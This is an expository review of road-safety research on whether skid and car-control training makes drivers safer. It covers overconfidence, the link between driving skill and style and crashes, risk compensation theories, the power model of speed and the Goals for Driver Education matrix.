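Proof that most drivers are overconfident would be weak evidence against skid courses, because it would apply to untrained drivers too. The case against the courses depends on evidence that training makes drivers judge their own skill less accurately.

### Self-ratings compared with observed driving

Overconfidence looks less common when researchers compare drivers' ratings of themselves with an examiner's. *Are novice drivers overconfident* made this comparison for driving test candidates in Finland and Sweden. About half of the Finns and 25% to 35% of the Swedes assessed themselves realistically on manoeuvring, economical driving and safety. Some of the others rated themselves too low, and the study concludes that most drivers did not overestimate their skill. Men were no more overconfident than women.

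*Self-assessed driver competence among novice drivers* reports more overestimation among Dutch candidates than among Finnish ones, possibly because Finnish learners practise assessing themselves. Candidates who failed the test were also more likely than those who passed to have overestimated themselves. Some of this difference would appear even if weaker drivers were no worse at judging themselves, because people who fail have low marks from the examiner, so if their self-rating is wrong, it is more likely to be too high.

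Test candidates may also be more modest than usual. *Optimism Bias* describes a study by McKenna and Myers (1997) in which drivers rated their skill and safety lower when they expected somebody to check. A learner about to drive with an examiner expects such a check. The same person might be much more confident a month later with friends in the car.

In an older British study, however, *Self-preserving assessments of skill* (1996), a driving instructor assessed more than 100 drivers, and the drivers' opinions of their own skill bore no relation to their ability. This is compatible with the Finnish and Swedish results. If most candidates and examiners choose a mark near the middle of the scale, they will often agree, even if the candidates can't tell whether they are better or worse than one another.

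It is also unclear which new drivers overestimate themselves most. *Analysis of coping capacities and cognitive biases of novice drivers* (2024) cites research in which less skilled drivers were poor judges of their own skill, but also a study by Kong in which experienced young student drivers overestimated their skill and inexperienced ones did not. The 2024 paper treats new drivers' high crash rate as a sign that they are less safe than they report. That is reasonable for new drivers as a group, but the crash rate doesn't show which of them are overconfident.

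### Whether confident drivers take more risks and crash more

Drivers who think highly of their skill report riskier driving. In *Drivers' assessment of their own driving ability*, Spolander (1983) surveyed about 1,300 Swedes who had held a licence for up to two years. Those who rated their driving skill higher drove faster and overtook more, but those who rated themselves highly as defensive drivers did not.

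People who already like speed may come to think of themselves as skilled, so confidence may not be the cause. A driver who overtakes every day without a crash has some reason to think they are good at it. Confidence also rises without any special course. In another article, Spolander notes that drivers' opinion of their ability grows quickly after they get a licence, especially among men. *The change of driving self-efficacy during and after driving training* followed 173 learners and found that their confidence rose during training and over the following year of driving, whatever their starting level. A skid course can therefore seem to raise confidence that would have risen anyway.

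Evidence is mixed on whether training increases risk-taking. In the randomised Australian motorcycle trial, coached riders reported more confidence and more speeding. The trained teenagers in Manitoba also rated their skill higher, but they reported no more risky driving than the others. The International Road Federation says that McKenna, Horswill and Alexander found less risk-taking after hazard perception training and more after training in motor skills. It gives no figures for either result, so this adds little to the evidence.

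*Understanding the social context of fatal road traffic collisions among young people*, a study of coroners' records, gives an example of fatal overconfidence. A man was racing a young woman at about 80 mph, two or three car lengths behind her. He told police that he did not consider the distance unsafe, although it gave him only about a third of a second to react. The study includes only fatal crashes, so it can't show how many equally confident drivers never crashed, or whether training played any part.

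The link from overconfidence to crashes is the least tested part of the argument. The Finnish researchers measured both confidence and crashes, but they used questionnaires, so they could not tell whether the drivers' extra confidence exceeded their real skill. A rise in crashes after a course would not prove overconfidence either, because the economic model of Norwegian skid training predicts a rise even when drivers judge the risk more accurately afterwards.

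### Why skid recovery fades

A driver who learns to recover from a skid may not need to do it for years. The International Road Federation quotes Mayhew and Simpson (2002), who suggest that skills from a short course may have eroded by the time an emergency comes one or two years later. Few people return to a skid track to practise, and practising skids on a public road is unsafe. Drivers retain steering and ordinary braking skills better because they use them on every trip.

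The actions are also hard to learn. SWOV points out that skid courses are too short to make complex and sometimes counterintuitive movements automatic. In a real skid, a frightened driver has no time to remember the lesson and is likely to react by reflex, for example by braking hard, even while knowing that it is wrong. A student can therefore do well after repeated practice, when the next skid is expected, and still fail on the road.

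Confidence may last longer than the skill because nothing corrects it. *Self-preserving assessments of skill* describes drivers' opinions of themselves as stable but inaccurate, formed in the absence of evidence to the contrary. A driver who never skids doesn't find out that the skill has gone. This could plausibly make drivers' judgments of their own skill less accurate over time, but Gregersen tested his learners after only a week, and the instructors in Montana never repeated their skid test. Testing skill and confidence together a year after a course would show whether confidence outlasts skill.

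### Confidence in the right things

The Finnish researchers responded to the overconfidence argument by saying that confidence need not be dangerous and that the risk depends on how drivers use their skill. A confident driver can still slow down before an icy bend and use skid-control skills only if the car slides. Some confidence also helps in an emergency, when a driver who panics may do nothing.

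Spolander's results give this reply some support, because only confidence in driving skill was associated with speed and overtaking. Drivers who were confident in their defensive driving had no reason to show it by going faster. The reply is less convincing as a defence of recovery training, since an afternoon of practising skid recovery mostly builds confidence in driving skill. To defend such a course, its organisers would need to show that graduates drive no faster on ice than they did before and still stay at home on the worst nights.

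## Driving skill and driving style as separate predictors of crashes

The young Swedes in Spolander's study drove faster if they were confident in their driving skill, but not if they were confident in their defensive driving. Two widely used questionnaires make a similar distinction between skill and style, so researchers can examine how each is related to crashes. Style predicts crashes weakly but fairly consistently, whether drivers report it or the police record it. Skill seldom predicts crashes, except among drivers who can't set their own pace and older drivers whose abilities are failing.

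### The two questionnaires

The Driver Skill Inventory asks drivers to rate 20 aspects of their driving from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong). Eleven concern control skills, such as fast reactions, controlling the vehicle and driving fluently. The other nine, called safety skills, include driving carefully, keeping to speed limits and staying calm in irritating situations. Most of these nine describe driving style more than ability.

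Lajunen and Gaygısız (2022) explain in *Born to Be a Risky Driver?* that the two scales measure whether drivers emphasise handling or safety when they assess themselves. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a driver handles a car well or drives safely.

The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire asks how often drivers did certain things in the past year, from 1 (never) to 6 (nearly all the time). The version common in recent research has four scales:

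| Scale | What it covers | Typical item |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Unintended mistakes that could be dangerous | Not checking the mirror before changing lanes |
| Lapses | Failures of attention or memory | Switching on the headlights instead of the wipers |
| Ordinary violations | Deliberate breaches of a rule or of safe practice | Ignoring the speed limit |
| Aggressive violations | Deliberate acts of hostility | Sounding the horn out of annoyance |

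Errors and lapses are more closely related to driving skill, while violations are more closely related to driving style. The two kinds of behaviour may also be linked to partly different temperament traits. Lajunen and Gaygısız cite a study of 101 drivers aged 75 or over in which several temperament scales correlated with errors but none with violations. The distinction was less clear in their own survey of 335 Turkish drivers, where cooperative people reported fewer errors, lapses and violations.

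### What young Finnish drivers reported

Lajunen and colleagues gave both questionnaires to 1,058 young Finns. Drivers with higher lifetime mileage rated their control skills higher and their safety skills lower. These differences were larger among men and most pronounced over the first 5,000 km. Age alone did not correlate with either rating.

The study compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that individual drivers change in this way. People who enjoy fast driving may drive more and so reach a high mileage sooner.

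The table shows how the self-rated skills correlated with reported behaviour. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| | Control skills | Safety skills |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violations | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| Aggressive violations | 0.34 | −0.51 |
| Lapses | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| Errors | −0.13 | −0.26 |

Drivers who thought they controlled the car well reported fewer mistakes but more deliberate violations. Drivers who rated their safety skills highly reported fewer of both.

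The largest figure, −0.60, partly reflects overlap between the questionnaires. Drivers rate how good they are at keeping to speed limits in one and report how often they break them in the other, so their answers should agree.

Part of the link between control skills and violations reflects differences between men and women. Men rated their control skills at 3.73 on average, against 3.12 for women, and reported more violations. A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that the correlation between control skills and ordinary violations would fall from 0.30 to about 0.14 among drivers of the same sex with the same safety rating. The remaining correlation is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

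Lajunen and colleagues conclude that young drivers who rate their control skills high and their safety skills low are the most likely to crash. This is plausible, but they didn't measure crashes. They also describe the high control ratings as overconfidence without testing how well anyone drove. Only about a third of the 3,000 people sent the questionnaires replied, and Lajunen and colleagues accept that the most reckless drivers may be among the least willing to reply.

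### How well violations and errors predict crashes

In 2010 de Winter and Dodou pooled the studies that compared answers to the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire with self-reported crashes. The average correlation was 0.13 for violations and 0.10 for errors. These correlations are small by the usual standards of psychology, although Lajunen and Gaygısız call such correlations moderate. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in crashes between drivers.

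Traffic offences predict crashes slightly better. A meta-analysis of 99 studies found an average correlation of 0.18 between offences and crashes over about three years (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.20). Part of this correlation comes from tickets that drivers received for the crash itself. In Californian data from 1965, leaving out those tickets lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.23.

Low correlations don't necessarily mean that drivers hardly differ in risk, because crashes are rare and depend heavily on chance. Suppose that drivers have an average of m crashes over a period, that the number each driver should expect varies around this average with a standard deviation of s, and that the rest is random. Even a perfect measure of each driver's risk would then have a correlation with crashes of only

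s ÷ √(m + s²)

If m is 0.3 over three years, roughly the figure in official records, and s is half of that, the highest possible correlation is 0.26. Over ten years at the same rates it would be 0.45, which helps explain why studies covering longer periods tend to find stronger correlations. A correlation of 0.18 could therefore be a large fraction of the highest possible.

Möller, Cullen and colleagues (2022), in *Driving offences and risk of subsequent crash in novice drivers*, followed 20,781 young drivers in New South Wales for about 12 years. The drivers had joined the DRIVE study in 2003 or 2004, when they had their first licence to drive alone. The researchers used official records to count each driver's offences up to the end of 2006 and crashes from 2007 to 2016. The last three columns of the table compare each group's crash rate with that of drivers with no offences, after adjustment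 for sex, age, weekly hours of driving and many other factors.

| Offences by the end of 2006 | Drivers | Crashed, 2007–2016 | Any crash | Crash with hospital admission or death | Single-vehicle crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,921 | 9.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 4,644 | 13.4% | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.62 |
| Two | 1,825 | 15.2% | 1.50 | 1.76 | 2.03 |
| Three or more | 1,391 | 22.4% | 2.25 | 2.87 | 3.28 |

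Only 129 drivers had a serious crash, so for these crashes only the ratio for three or more offences is statistically significant. In every offence group, the ratio is highest for single-vehicle crashes. This is consistent with an effect of driving style, since another driver is less likely to be at fault in a single-vehicle crash.

These figures describe a weaker relationship than a correlation of 0.18, although they look much more impressive. If "three or more" offences counts as three, the correlation between offences and having crashed is only about 0.10. Repeat offenders crashed more than twice as often as others, yet they made up only an eighth of the drivers who crashed. Just over half of those who crashed had no recorded offence. Offences are therefore useful for comparing crash risk between groups but are a poor way to pick out the individuals who will crash.

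The link between offences and later crashes depended on the type of offence. Drivers with a reckless driving offence had three times the rate of serious crashes, but exceeding the speed limit by no more than 15 km/h had no clear link with later crashes of any kind. Drivers with offences other than speeding or reckless driving had a 43% higher crash rate, and the most common of these offences was failing to display the plates that mark a new driver. A missing plate can hardly cause a crash years later, so part of the link must come from the sort of person who breaks rules.

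Time spent driving may explain some of it too. Repeat offenders drove an average of 14.6 hours a week at the start, against 7.5 for drivers with no offences. Möller and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but not for changes in how much people drove over the following decade.

The DRIVE drivers had also answered questions about risk-taking, thrill-seeking, alcohol and drugs. Adjusting for these answers, and for training and experience, barely changed the ratio for three or more offences, from 2.22 to 2.25. Möller and colleagues suggest that what young drivers say about their risk-taking may differ from what they do. Repeat offenders were also more confident in their ability, with 27% rating their driving "much better" than other people's, compared with 16% of drivers with no offences.

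### The dispute over self-reports

Anders af Wåhlberg, a Swedish psychologist, and several colleagues have argued that much of the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire's apparent success in predicting crashes comes from the way people answer questions. In most of the studies, drivers reported both their behaviour and their crashes. Drivers who want to make a good impression may play down both, while frank drivers admit to both. Drivers who have just reported two crashes may also feel obliged to call themselves careless. Any of these tendencies would produce a correlation between reported violations and reported crashes, even if actual violations and crashes were unrelated.

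Lie scales are sets of questions designed to detect people who present themselves too favourably. In some studies, scores on these scales were related to the crashes drivers reported but not to those in independent records. Answers to the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire also predict self-reported crashes better than recorded ones, even when researchers allow for the number of crashes.

The meta-analysis of traffic offences found a similar gap between self-reports and official records. In Canada, the correlation between offences and crashes averaged 0.29 in self-reports and 0.11 in official records. The figures were 0.14 and 0.03 in Australia and New Zealand, and 0.26 and 0.21 in the United States.

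One reply is that official records miss minor crashes, and having fewer crashes to predict lowers the maximum possible correlation. The researchers estimated that if drivers averaged one crash each, the correlations would be nearly identical, at 0.26 for self-reports and 0.25 for records. But this estimate pooled all the countries. Within Canada, and within Australia and New Zealand, the gap remained after adjustment for the number of offences, although the Canadian comparison used only seven samples. In the United States, which had the most data, the adjusted gap was small and not statistically significant.

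Lajunen and colleagues instead point out that they had promised respondents confidentiality, and they cite earlier research in which the wish to look good had little effect on answers to the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire. These points address only one of the possible distortions, and the researchers accept that relying on self-reports may have inflated some of their correlations.

Recorded speeds are a better defence of the questionnaire. In studies that measured how fast people drove, those who admitted to more violations drove faster, with an average correlation of about 0.24, while those who admitted to more errors did not. The violation scale therefore reflects something about how people drive. The DRIVE results can't be an artefact of self-reporting, because the offences and crashes both came from official records. Af Wåhlberg and his colleagues are probably right that questionnaires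 exaggerate the link between style and crashes, but they haven't shown that there is no link.

### Measured skill in Helsinki buses and trams

Drivers' ratings of their own skill are poor evidence of whether real skill prevents crashes. Evans notes that tests of real skill have mostly failed to predict crashes among ordinary drivers who aren't old. In DeKalb County, the students who drove best on a road test crashed as often as graduates of the short course.

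The strongest exception is Häkkinen's study of Helsinki bus and tram drivers, whose crash rates also stayed stable over long periods. Evans adds that companies can now use screening to identify fleet drivers with an above-average crash risk, but that no such screening exists for ordinary driving.

Evans attributes the Helsinki result to the timetable. A clumsy private motorist can keep a safe margin by slowing down, leaving a longer gap or avoiding the city centre, but a clumsy tram driver can't slow down for long without running late. Evans suggests that keeping closely to the timetable is a sign of skill.

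Drivers' crash rates may be stable because some drivers spend more time on the road year after year. *Accident proneness of bus drivers; controlling for exposure* tested this by comparing full-time bus drivers, who all work similar hours, with part-timers, whose hours could be expected to differ. If exposure were the reason, the part-timers' crash records should have been more consistent from one period to the next, but they were less consistent. The test is only suggestive, because part-timers presumably have fewer crashes, which would lower the correlation between periods anyway. A stable crash record is also compatible with either a stable temperament or stable skill.

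Driving the same bus route to the same timetable doesn't remove every difference in style either. Af Wåhlberg, in *Driver Celeration Behavior and the Prediction of Traffic Accidents*, measured how much bus drivers changed speed on their routes in real traffic. In several samples, this measure had a correlation of around 0.20 with crashes over two years for which the drivers were at least partly responsible. Frequent hard braking may reflect style, if the driver is impatient, or skill, if the driver fails to see a queue in time. The Helsinki results may therefore not separate skill from style as cleanly as Evans's explanation implies.

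The finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that skill is irrelevant to safety. Evans doesn't say how large the correlations were, so it is unclear how much of the difference between drivers the tests explained.

### Older drivers

Evans accepts that older drivers' crash rates rise as their performance declines. This at first seems to conflict with the explanation for Helsinki, because older drivers can choose their own pace and could compensate for slowing reactions by driving more gently.

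Many older drivers probably make driving easier for themselves by being cautious, but they can do this only up to a point. A driver turning across oncoming traffic has to judge a gap that depends on other people's speed, so driving slowly doesn't help. Caution can't compensate for abilities that fall below what such situations require. Skill should therefore matter little among drivers who have more than enough of it and a good deal among those who have too little, which is roughly what Evans describes.

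In Canadian records analysed by Daigneault, Joly and Frigon (2002), the average numbers of offences and crashes per driver over three years changed in opposite directions with age.

| Age | Offences | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 65–69 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 70–74 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 75–79 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 80 or over | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The oldest drivers had fewer than half as many offences as those in their late sixties, but one and a half times as many crashes. The most likely reason is that their driving style had become more careful while their ability had declined. Driving less would also reduce offences, but it should have reduced crashes too. Part of the rise in crashes may be because elderly people's crashes are recorded more fully.

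### When skill and style pull in opposite directions

The questionnaire correlations show how a real benefit of skill could disappear from crash records. Among the young Finns, control skills correlated at 0.30 with ordinary violations, and in de Winter and Dodou's data violations correlated at 0.13 with crashes. If violations cause crashes, the extra violations of people with high control skills would produce a correlation between skill and crashes of about 0.04 (0.30 × 0.13). Making fewer errors would offset only about 0.01 of this (0.13 × 0.10). If good control also helped drivers in emergencies by an amount equivalent to a correlation of −0.03, skill would appear to have no effect on crashes.

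This calculation is only an illustration, because it treats self-rated skill as real skill and correlations as causes. But the quantities are realistic, and they are so small that a study would need nearly 9,000 drivers to detect a correlation of 0.03 reliably.

The effects of skill and style may also depend on each other. Lajunen and colleagues describe a study by Sümer and colleagues (2006), who expected drivers with high control ratings and low safety ratings to be the most dangerous. Control ratings changed the effect of safety ratings on six of eight outcomes, including crashes, tickets and motorway speed. Control skill could therefore matter for some drivers even if its average effect is close to zero. This study also relied on drivers' own ratings, so it shows that confidence in handling a car is riskier without a concern for safety, but not whether the same is true of actual ability.

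## Why drivers may spend extra skill on speed

The young Finnish drivers who rated their control of the car highly also reported more violations. Drivers may respond to greater skill by driving faster. Researchers have several theories about this response, and they disagree about how much of the safety benefit of skill remains when drivers speed up.

### What drivers try to keep constant

The boldest theory is risk homeostasis. In *Target Risk 2*, the Canadian psychologist Wilde argues that antilock brakes, seat-belt laws and similar measures fail because they do not change how much risk people are willing to take. In his theory, each driver has a target level of risk, which works like the setting on a thermostat. The target depends on what the driver stands to gain or lose from risky and careful driving, such as time saved, a speeding fine or an insurance discount. In this theory, a driver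 who becomes more skilled feels less risk than the target, so they drive faster or pay less attention until the two match again, and crashes per hour of driving return to their old rate.

The Finnish psychologists Näätänen and Summala assume instead that drivers feel no risk most of the time. In their zero-risk theory, drivers keep safety margins, such as the gap to the car in front, and feel afraid only when a margin gets too small. They want to go faster because they are in a hurry or enjoy speed. With practice, they stop being afraid of taking a bend at a speed that once felt dangerous, so they gradually drive faster until fear or a speed limit stops them. The theory predicts that new skill tends to raise speed, but not that crashes return to a fixed level. A driver with no wish to go faster could keep the whole safety benefit of the new skill.

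In the task-capability model of Ray Fuller, an Irish psychologist, drivers keep the difficulty of driving within a range they find comfortable, mostly by changing speed. Driving is easy when a driver's capability is well above what the road demands, and the driver loses control when the demand is greater than the capability. The model predicts that drivers with better car control will speed up on an icy road because it feels easier to them. It also predicts more caution when capability falls. In an experiment that Evans describes in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), Fuller had 12 army drivers follow another truck for 11 hours a day on four consecutive days. They left longer gaps as they grew tired.

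Economists treat speed as a trade-off between time and danger. Suppose that a driver loses a/v per kilometre to travel time and bv² to expected crashes, where v is speed and a and b are constants. The total loss is lowest when v³ = a/(2b). If training cuts b by 10%, the best speed rises by 3.6%, so crash risk falls by 3.5% instead of 10%. A driver who makes this trade-off therefore uses about two-thirds of the safety benefit to go faster.

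Evans doubts that people drive like this, because the idea assumes that they want every trip to end as soon as possible. He mentions a survey in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants had no destination and were just keeping cool in an air-conditioned car.

### Evans's feedback factor

Evans also proposed a formula that measures how much drivers adapt without assuming why they do it:

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change in safety

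The expected change is what would happen if everyone drove exactly as before, and f stands for feedback. For a course that should cut crashes by 10%, the formula gives these results:

| f | Crashes | What drivers do with the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% fewer | Keep it and become more careful as well |
| 0 | 10% fewer | Keep all of it |
| −0.5 | 5% fewer | Spend half of it |
| −1 | No change | Spend all of it |
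| −2 | 10% more | Spend twice as much as they gained |

Risk homeostasis predicts an f of −1 for any measure that does not change drivers' target level of risk, and the economic example above gives about −0.65. The zero-risk theory and Fuller's model do not predict a specific value, because the result depends on drivers' motives and on how well they judge their own ability.

An f below −1 means a safety measure does harm. Evans gives the example of painted crosswalks. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians on 400 painted crosswalks and 31 on 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. He tentatively puts racing drivers in the same category.

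### How little extra speed cancels a gain in skill

Under the power rule, a change in speed multiplies the number of crashes by

(new speed ÷ old speed)^P

According to Evans, the risk of any crash rises with the square of speed, the risk of a serious-injury crash with the cube, and the risk of a fatal crash with the fourth power. If new skill cuts these risks by 10% at any given speed, a driver returns to the old risk by driving about 5% faster for all crashes, 4% faster for serious-injury crashes and 3% faster for fatal crashes.

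Newer research suggests higher values of P. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) combines studies of roads where a new speed limit or a change in enforcement had altered average speeds. On some Norwegian roads, for example, cutting the limit from 80 to 70 km/h lowered the average speed from 75.3 to 71.2 km/h, and deaths fell by 29%, which implies a P of about 6. Across all the studies, the best estimates were 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes.

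| Outcome | P | Extra speed that cancels a 10% benefit | New speed for a driver who used to do 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 2 | 5.4% | 84.3 km/h |
| Serious-injury crashes | 3 | 3.6% | 82.9 km/h |
| Fatal crashes | 4 | 2.7% | 82.1 km/h |
| Injury crashes, 2019 estimate | 3.9 | 2.7% | 82.2 km/h |
| Deaths, 2019 estimate | 5.5 | 1.9% | 81.5 km/h |

A driver who went 5.4% faster would have as many crashes as before the training, but 11% more fatal ones. The value of f therefore depends on which crashes researchers count. If the driver went only 3% faster, f would be about −0.55 for all crashes and −1.13 for fatal crashes. Researchers who counted every crash could then report a modest success even though the risk of a fatal crash had risen slightly.

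The 2019 estimates are less certain than they look. They rest on 18 results for deaths and 31 for injury crashes, and a simple weighted average of the same results gives 4.4 and 2.4, much closer to the old rule. An earlier synthesis, *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, used 526 estimates from 115 studies and also found that the power rule fits well, but with smaller effects in towns than on rural roads. Elvik and colleagues suggest that speed may matter more than it used to because safety systems have improved. A modern car might just avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, whereas an older car would have crashed at both speeds.

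Another formula, in which risk rises by a fixed percentage for every extra km/h, fits the data about as well. With its 2019 coefficients, driving 1.8 km/h faster cancels a 10% cut in injury crashes, and driving 1.3 km/h faster cancels a 10% cut in deaths, at any starting speed.

These figures describe the average speed of all traffic, but a newly skilled driver changes only their own speed. Elvik and colleagues reanalysed the Australian studies of individual cars and concluded that speed has about the same effect for one driver, or perhaps a slightly weaker one. Their method probably understates the effect. They used the share of sampled cars at each speed that had crashed, which in one study was 29 out of 234 at 60 km/h. That share could rise only about eightfold before reaching 100%, whereas the original analysis put the risk at 80 km/h at about 30 times the risk at 60 km/h. The original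 estimate may be too high, though, because people who speed may also take other risks.

### When drivers misjudge how much they have gained

Drivers can respond only to an improvement they notice, and they may misjudge its size. In the economic model of Norwegian skid training, a course lowers perceived risk more than real risk. The 29% rise in crashes in the earlier example corresponds to an f of about −3.9. Under the power rule with P at 2, drivers would have to go about 20% faster to feel as much danger as before, for example 72 km/h on an icy road where they used to drive at 60. Researchers could easily detect a change that large at the roadside, unless drivers responded in another way, such as by driving on more icy days.

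Misjudging risk can also make drivers safer. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, deaths fell, although many people had expected more crashes. Insurance claims dropped by 40% and returned to normal within six weeks, while deaths took about two years to do so. Drivers probably overestimated how much more dangerous the roads had become, and so drove more carefully than they needed to. By contrast, drivers do not notice reinforcing beams inside a car door, so they drive as before and keep the whole safety benefit. Evans knows of no safety change invisible to road users that has measurably changed their behaviour.

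### Antilock brakes in Munich taxis

Antilock brakes, like driving skill, let a driver do more with the car. They stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer and usually stops sooner. A German researcher looked at crashes of cars without antilock brakes and predicted that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the best-known test of whether drivers give up this benefit. Researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. They collected crash data from 1981 to 1983 and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Random assignment was important because German insurers had found higher crash rates in cars with antilock brakes, but riskier drivers may have chosen to buy those cars.

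The taxis with antilock brakes did not crash less often. According to Evans, they had fewer crashes of some types but more of others, with no net change. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, writes that they had somewhat more crashes. Both accounts would fit a small excess of crashes that could be due to chance. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers had compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

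If the total number of crashes did not change, f was about −1. But Evans reports that the extra crashes were less severe than those the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm. The lower severity also suggests that the taxi drivers responded more by becoming less attentive and cautious than by driving faster, because higher speeds should have made crashes more severe. Taxi drivers may also adapt more than other people, since they can earn more by finishing a trip sooner.

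Later data from ordinary drivers also fell short of the early hopes:

- In American crash studies that NHTSA summarised, an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes cancelled almost all of the safety advantage.
- Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, studied seven General Motors cars that had antilock brakes as standard in 1992 but did not offer them in 1991. The 1992 cars had relatively fewer crashes on wet roads and with pedestrians.
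- American data from after 1995, when public campaigns began to teach drivers how to use the brakes, show 6% fewer non-fatal crashes for cars but almost no net change in fatal ones. Fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%, while fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13%.

A small increase in speed would produce the last result. If antilock brakes cut all crashes by about 12% at a given speed and drivers went 3% faster, the power rule predicts 6% fewer crashes and no change in fatal ones. But the rise in cars running off the road has other possible explanations. Some drivers took their foot off the brake when the system started working, and others may have panicked and steered off the road, which is hard to do when the wheels lock.

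### Where full compensation fails

Compulsory seat belts saved lives, which would not have happened if drivers always returned to a target level of risk. Evans finds that deaths fell by about as much as expected from the protection belts give in a crash, and he estimates that f, the behavioural feedback parameter, is between −0.1 and 0.2.

A Canadian study found no sign that belted drivers took more risks. Belt use in Newfoundland rose from 16% to 77% when the province began to enforce a seat-belt law, but hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Researchers measured speeds, following distances, left turns across traffic and stopping at amber lights in both provinces. Behaviour changed in much the same way in both, except that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways.

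In Britain, John Adams, a supporter of risk homeostasis, warned that drivers who felt safer wearing seat belts would endanger pedestrians and cyclists. Parliament asked for a study of the seat belt law's effects, and Pfafferott says that the results, two years later, did not confirm Adams's fears.

Evans also notes that the death rate per mile on one class of American rural road was more than nine times the rate on urban interstates. That gap is too large to disappear when the figures are converted to crashes per hour. A supporter of risk homeostasis could explain a fall in deaths over several decades by a fall in people's target level of risk, but this doesn't explain a difference between two types of road at the same time. O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, reject Wilde's claim that road-safety research has validated his theory. Critics of full compensation can still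 accept that skilled drivers may be no safer, since O'Neill and Williams themselves carried out the 1974 comparison of racing drivers.

However, drivers' response to seat belts is a poor guide to what they do with new skill, because a belt makes a crash less harmful but doesn't help anyone corner or brake. An OECD expert group concluded that drivers are more likely to adapt to a change if they notice it, get immediate feedback, feel safer, can do things they couldn't do before and can use it to satisfy motives such as thrill-seeking. Better car control meets all these conditions. So f could be close to 0 for seat belts and close to −1 for skill. Risk homeostasis fails as a general law, but its prediction for car control could still be roughly right.

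### Measured speeds and safety margins

The best direct evidence comes from changing a car in ways that have a similar effect to greater skill. Evans and a colleague set a test car's acceleration to either normal or restricted and asked drivers for the last moment at which they would be willing to cross in front of an oncoming car. Normal acceleration gave drivers 0.50 seconds more to spare, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, giving up about three-quarters of the extra margin. The experiment took place on private roads, and drivers may behave differently when they know researchers are watching.

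A Swedish team measured speeds on a public road without the drivers' knowledge. Cars with studded tyres took a curve faster than cars without them, but not fast enough to use up all the extra grip. Drivers who fit studded tyres may differ from those who don't, so the tyres may not explain all of the difference in speed. Researchers have also found that drivers follow the car in front more closely when their own car has antilock brakes.

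All three results show drivers using up some of the benefit of an improvement, and the first two suggest that they also keep some of it. Skill may differ from tyres and engines because drivers can misjudge how much they have learnt.

Few studies of driver training measured speed before and after a course. The evidence that coached motorcyclists in Victoria sped more came from their own reports. The Norwegian studies of skid courses compared crashes, and the Finnish surveys asked about confidence and crashes, so neither can show whether drivers went faster on ice afterwards. A phone app or a recorder in the car could log speeds for a few weeks before a course and several months after it, with a randomly chosen control group that took the course later. The study would need many trips per driver, because an increase of about 2 km/h at 80 km/h is enough to cancel a 10% cut in fatal crashes.

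## Training aimed at judgement, motives and practice

If drivers use much of a new skill to go faster, teaching them more car control may do little for safety. A course might do more if it also changed what they want from driving. Hatakka, Keskinen and colleagues (2002) set out this approach in *From control of the vehicle to personal self-control*, and arranged the aims of driver training in a table called the Goals for Driver Education (GDE) matrix.

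### The GDE matrix and a drive home at night

The matrix has four levels. The lowest is control of the car, followed by traffic situations, the purpose and circumstances of a trip, and a person's goals and skills for life. At each level, drivers need knowledge and skills, an awareness of what raises risk, and a realistic view of themselves.

The table applies all 12 cells to a 19-year-old man driving three friends home from a party at two in the morning. The topics mostly follow *GDE-matrisen*, a version from STR, the Swedish driving schools' association.

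| Level | Knowledge and skills | Risk-increasing factors | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and skills for life | Understands how his age, friends and way of life affect his driving | Likes thrills and goes along with the group | Knows that he finds it hard to refuse a dare |
| Goals and context of the trip | Can plan the route, the time and another way of getting home | Is tired, has had a drink and has young passengers | Admits that he offered to drive to impress his friends |
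| Traffic situations | Knows the rules and spots danger early | Follows too closely and breaks the speed limit | Knows that his usual style is fast |
| Control of the car | Can steer and brake, and knows how grip limits both | Has worn tyres on a wet road | Knows that he has never braked hard in the rain |

Suppose a driver slides off the road on a bend. At the lowest level, he failed to control the car. At the next level, he took the bend too fast. At the level of the trip, he drove while tired and with three friends urging him on, when he could have called a taxi. At the highest level, he would rather take a risk than look timid in front of his friends. A skid course deals mainly with the lowest level, and he would not have needed those skills on this trip if he had taken a taxi.

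Some risks belong to more than one level. Keskinen (2015), in *GDE*, lists alcohol both under goals for life, where a person's drinking habits matter, and under the trip, where it matters whether the driver has been drinking that night. STR does the same with slippery roads, which affect both whether someone sets out and how they drive.

### Evidence that the upper levels matter

Hatakka and colleagues describe their paper as an analytical summary, not an empirical study, so the matrix is not evidence that any course works. There is better evidence that the upper levels affect crashes. In *Learning to Drive Safely*, a review of how novices learn, Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016) report that carrying teenage passengers, particularly more than one, doubles a teenage novice's risk of a fatal crash, while carrying an adult lowers it. In simulator experiments, young men took more risks with a passenger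 who seemed to accept risk than with one who seemed cautious. The researchers assigned the passengers at random, so differences in driving skill are an unlikely explanation.

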